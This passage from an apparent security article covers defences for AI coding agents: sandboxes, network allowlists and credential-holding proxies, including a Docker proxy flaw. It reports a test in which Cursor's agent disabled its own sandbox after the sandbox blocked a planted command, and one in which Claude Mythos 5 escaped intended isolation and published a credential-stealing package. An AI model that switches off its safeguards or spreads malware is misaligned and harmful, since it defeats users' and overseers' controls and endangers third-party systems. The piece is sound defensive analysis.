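These measures are all meant to keep hostile code from running. A sandbox limits what the code can do if it runs anyway, but only if it runs inside the sandbox. Many coding agents sandbox only their shell commands. The tampered extension ran in the editor itself, so the developer would have had to isolate the whole editor to contain it.

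The agent also must not be able to switch off the sandbox. In one of Forever's tests, Cursor's sandbox blocked a planted command, and the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the planted text didn't suggest doing so. The user had approved the command with one keypress. Cursor has since fixed the flaw. Matsuoka recommends placing such controls outside the agent, where neither the model nor a plugin can change them.

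Configuration mistakes can have the same effect. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The model published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

A list of permitted network addresses reduces the damage further. It could have blocked the extension's tunnel to the attacker's server and the redirected traffic in Forever's Claude Code test, if the extension or agent could not bypass it. The list would also have to cover DNS lookups, because the 0DIN attack fetched its command through DNS.

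Such a list can't stop data from leaving through a service the developer needs. The Nx malware uploaded stolen secrets to GitHub, which most developers have to allow. To stop such uploads, the harness would have to tell one repository or account from another, or keep the secrets away from the hostile code.

### A proxy that holds the credentials

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in isolated virtual machines, takes the second approach. The agent can use an API key without having it:

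1. A program in the sandbox sends a request to a service, such as Anthropic's API, without the real key.
2. The request passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy adds the key and sends the request on.
4. The service's answer returns to the sandbox.

If the key is kept outside the sandbox, hostile code inside can search every file and environment variable without finding it. This would defeat most of the credential thefts described so far, whether the attacker used a tool call, an install script or a tampered plugin. It would also protect the key when no monitor recognised the attempted theft.

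However, the proxy has to send each key only to the right place. On 30 November 2026, Docker patched a flaw that sometimes caused it to send keys elsewhere. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, had found that a change to a third-party agent kit, which configures an agent for the sandbox, could send keys to destinations the developer had never approved. According to PCQuest, the developer received no new request for approval.

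The attacker did not need to escape from the virtual machine, because the proxy delivered the key. This is the "confused deputy" problem that David C described for language models, although here the deputy was ordinary software. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test credential, and the published findings don't show widespread attacks.

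The flaw was in how Docker enforced the rule, not in the idea of a credential proxy. Unlike a language model, a proxy can check a destination against a fixed list and produce the same result every time. Version 0.55.0 restricts both API keys and login tokens to approved destinations. But the proxy is now a valuable target because one mistake in it can expose the keys for every service it handles.

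Even when a proxy protects the key perfectly, a hijacked agent can still use the proxy to push private code to a public repository or run up a large bill for AI services, because both requests go to approved destinations. The attacker loses that access when the session ends, whereas a stolen key works until someone revokes it. Limiting each key's permissions reduces the remaining damage. For example, a token that can only read one repository can't publish code from it, even if the proxy approves the request.
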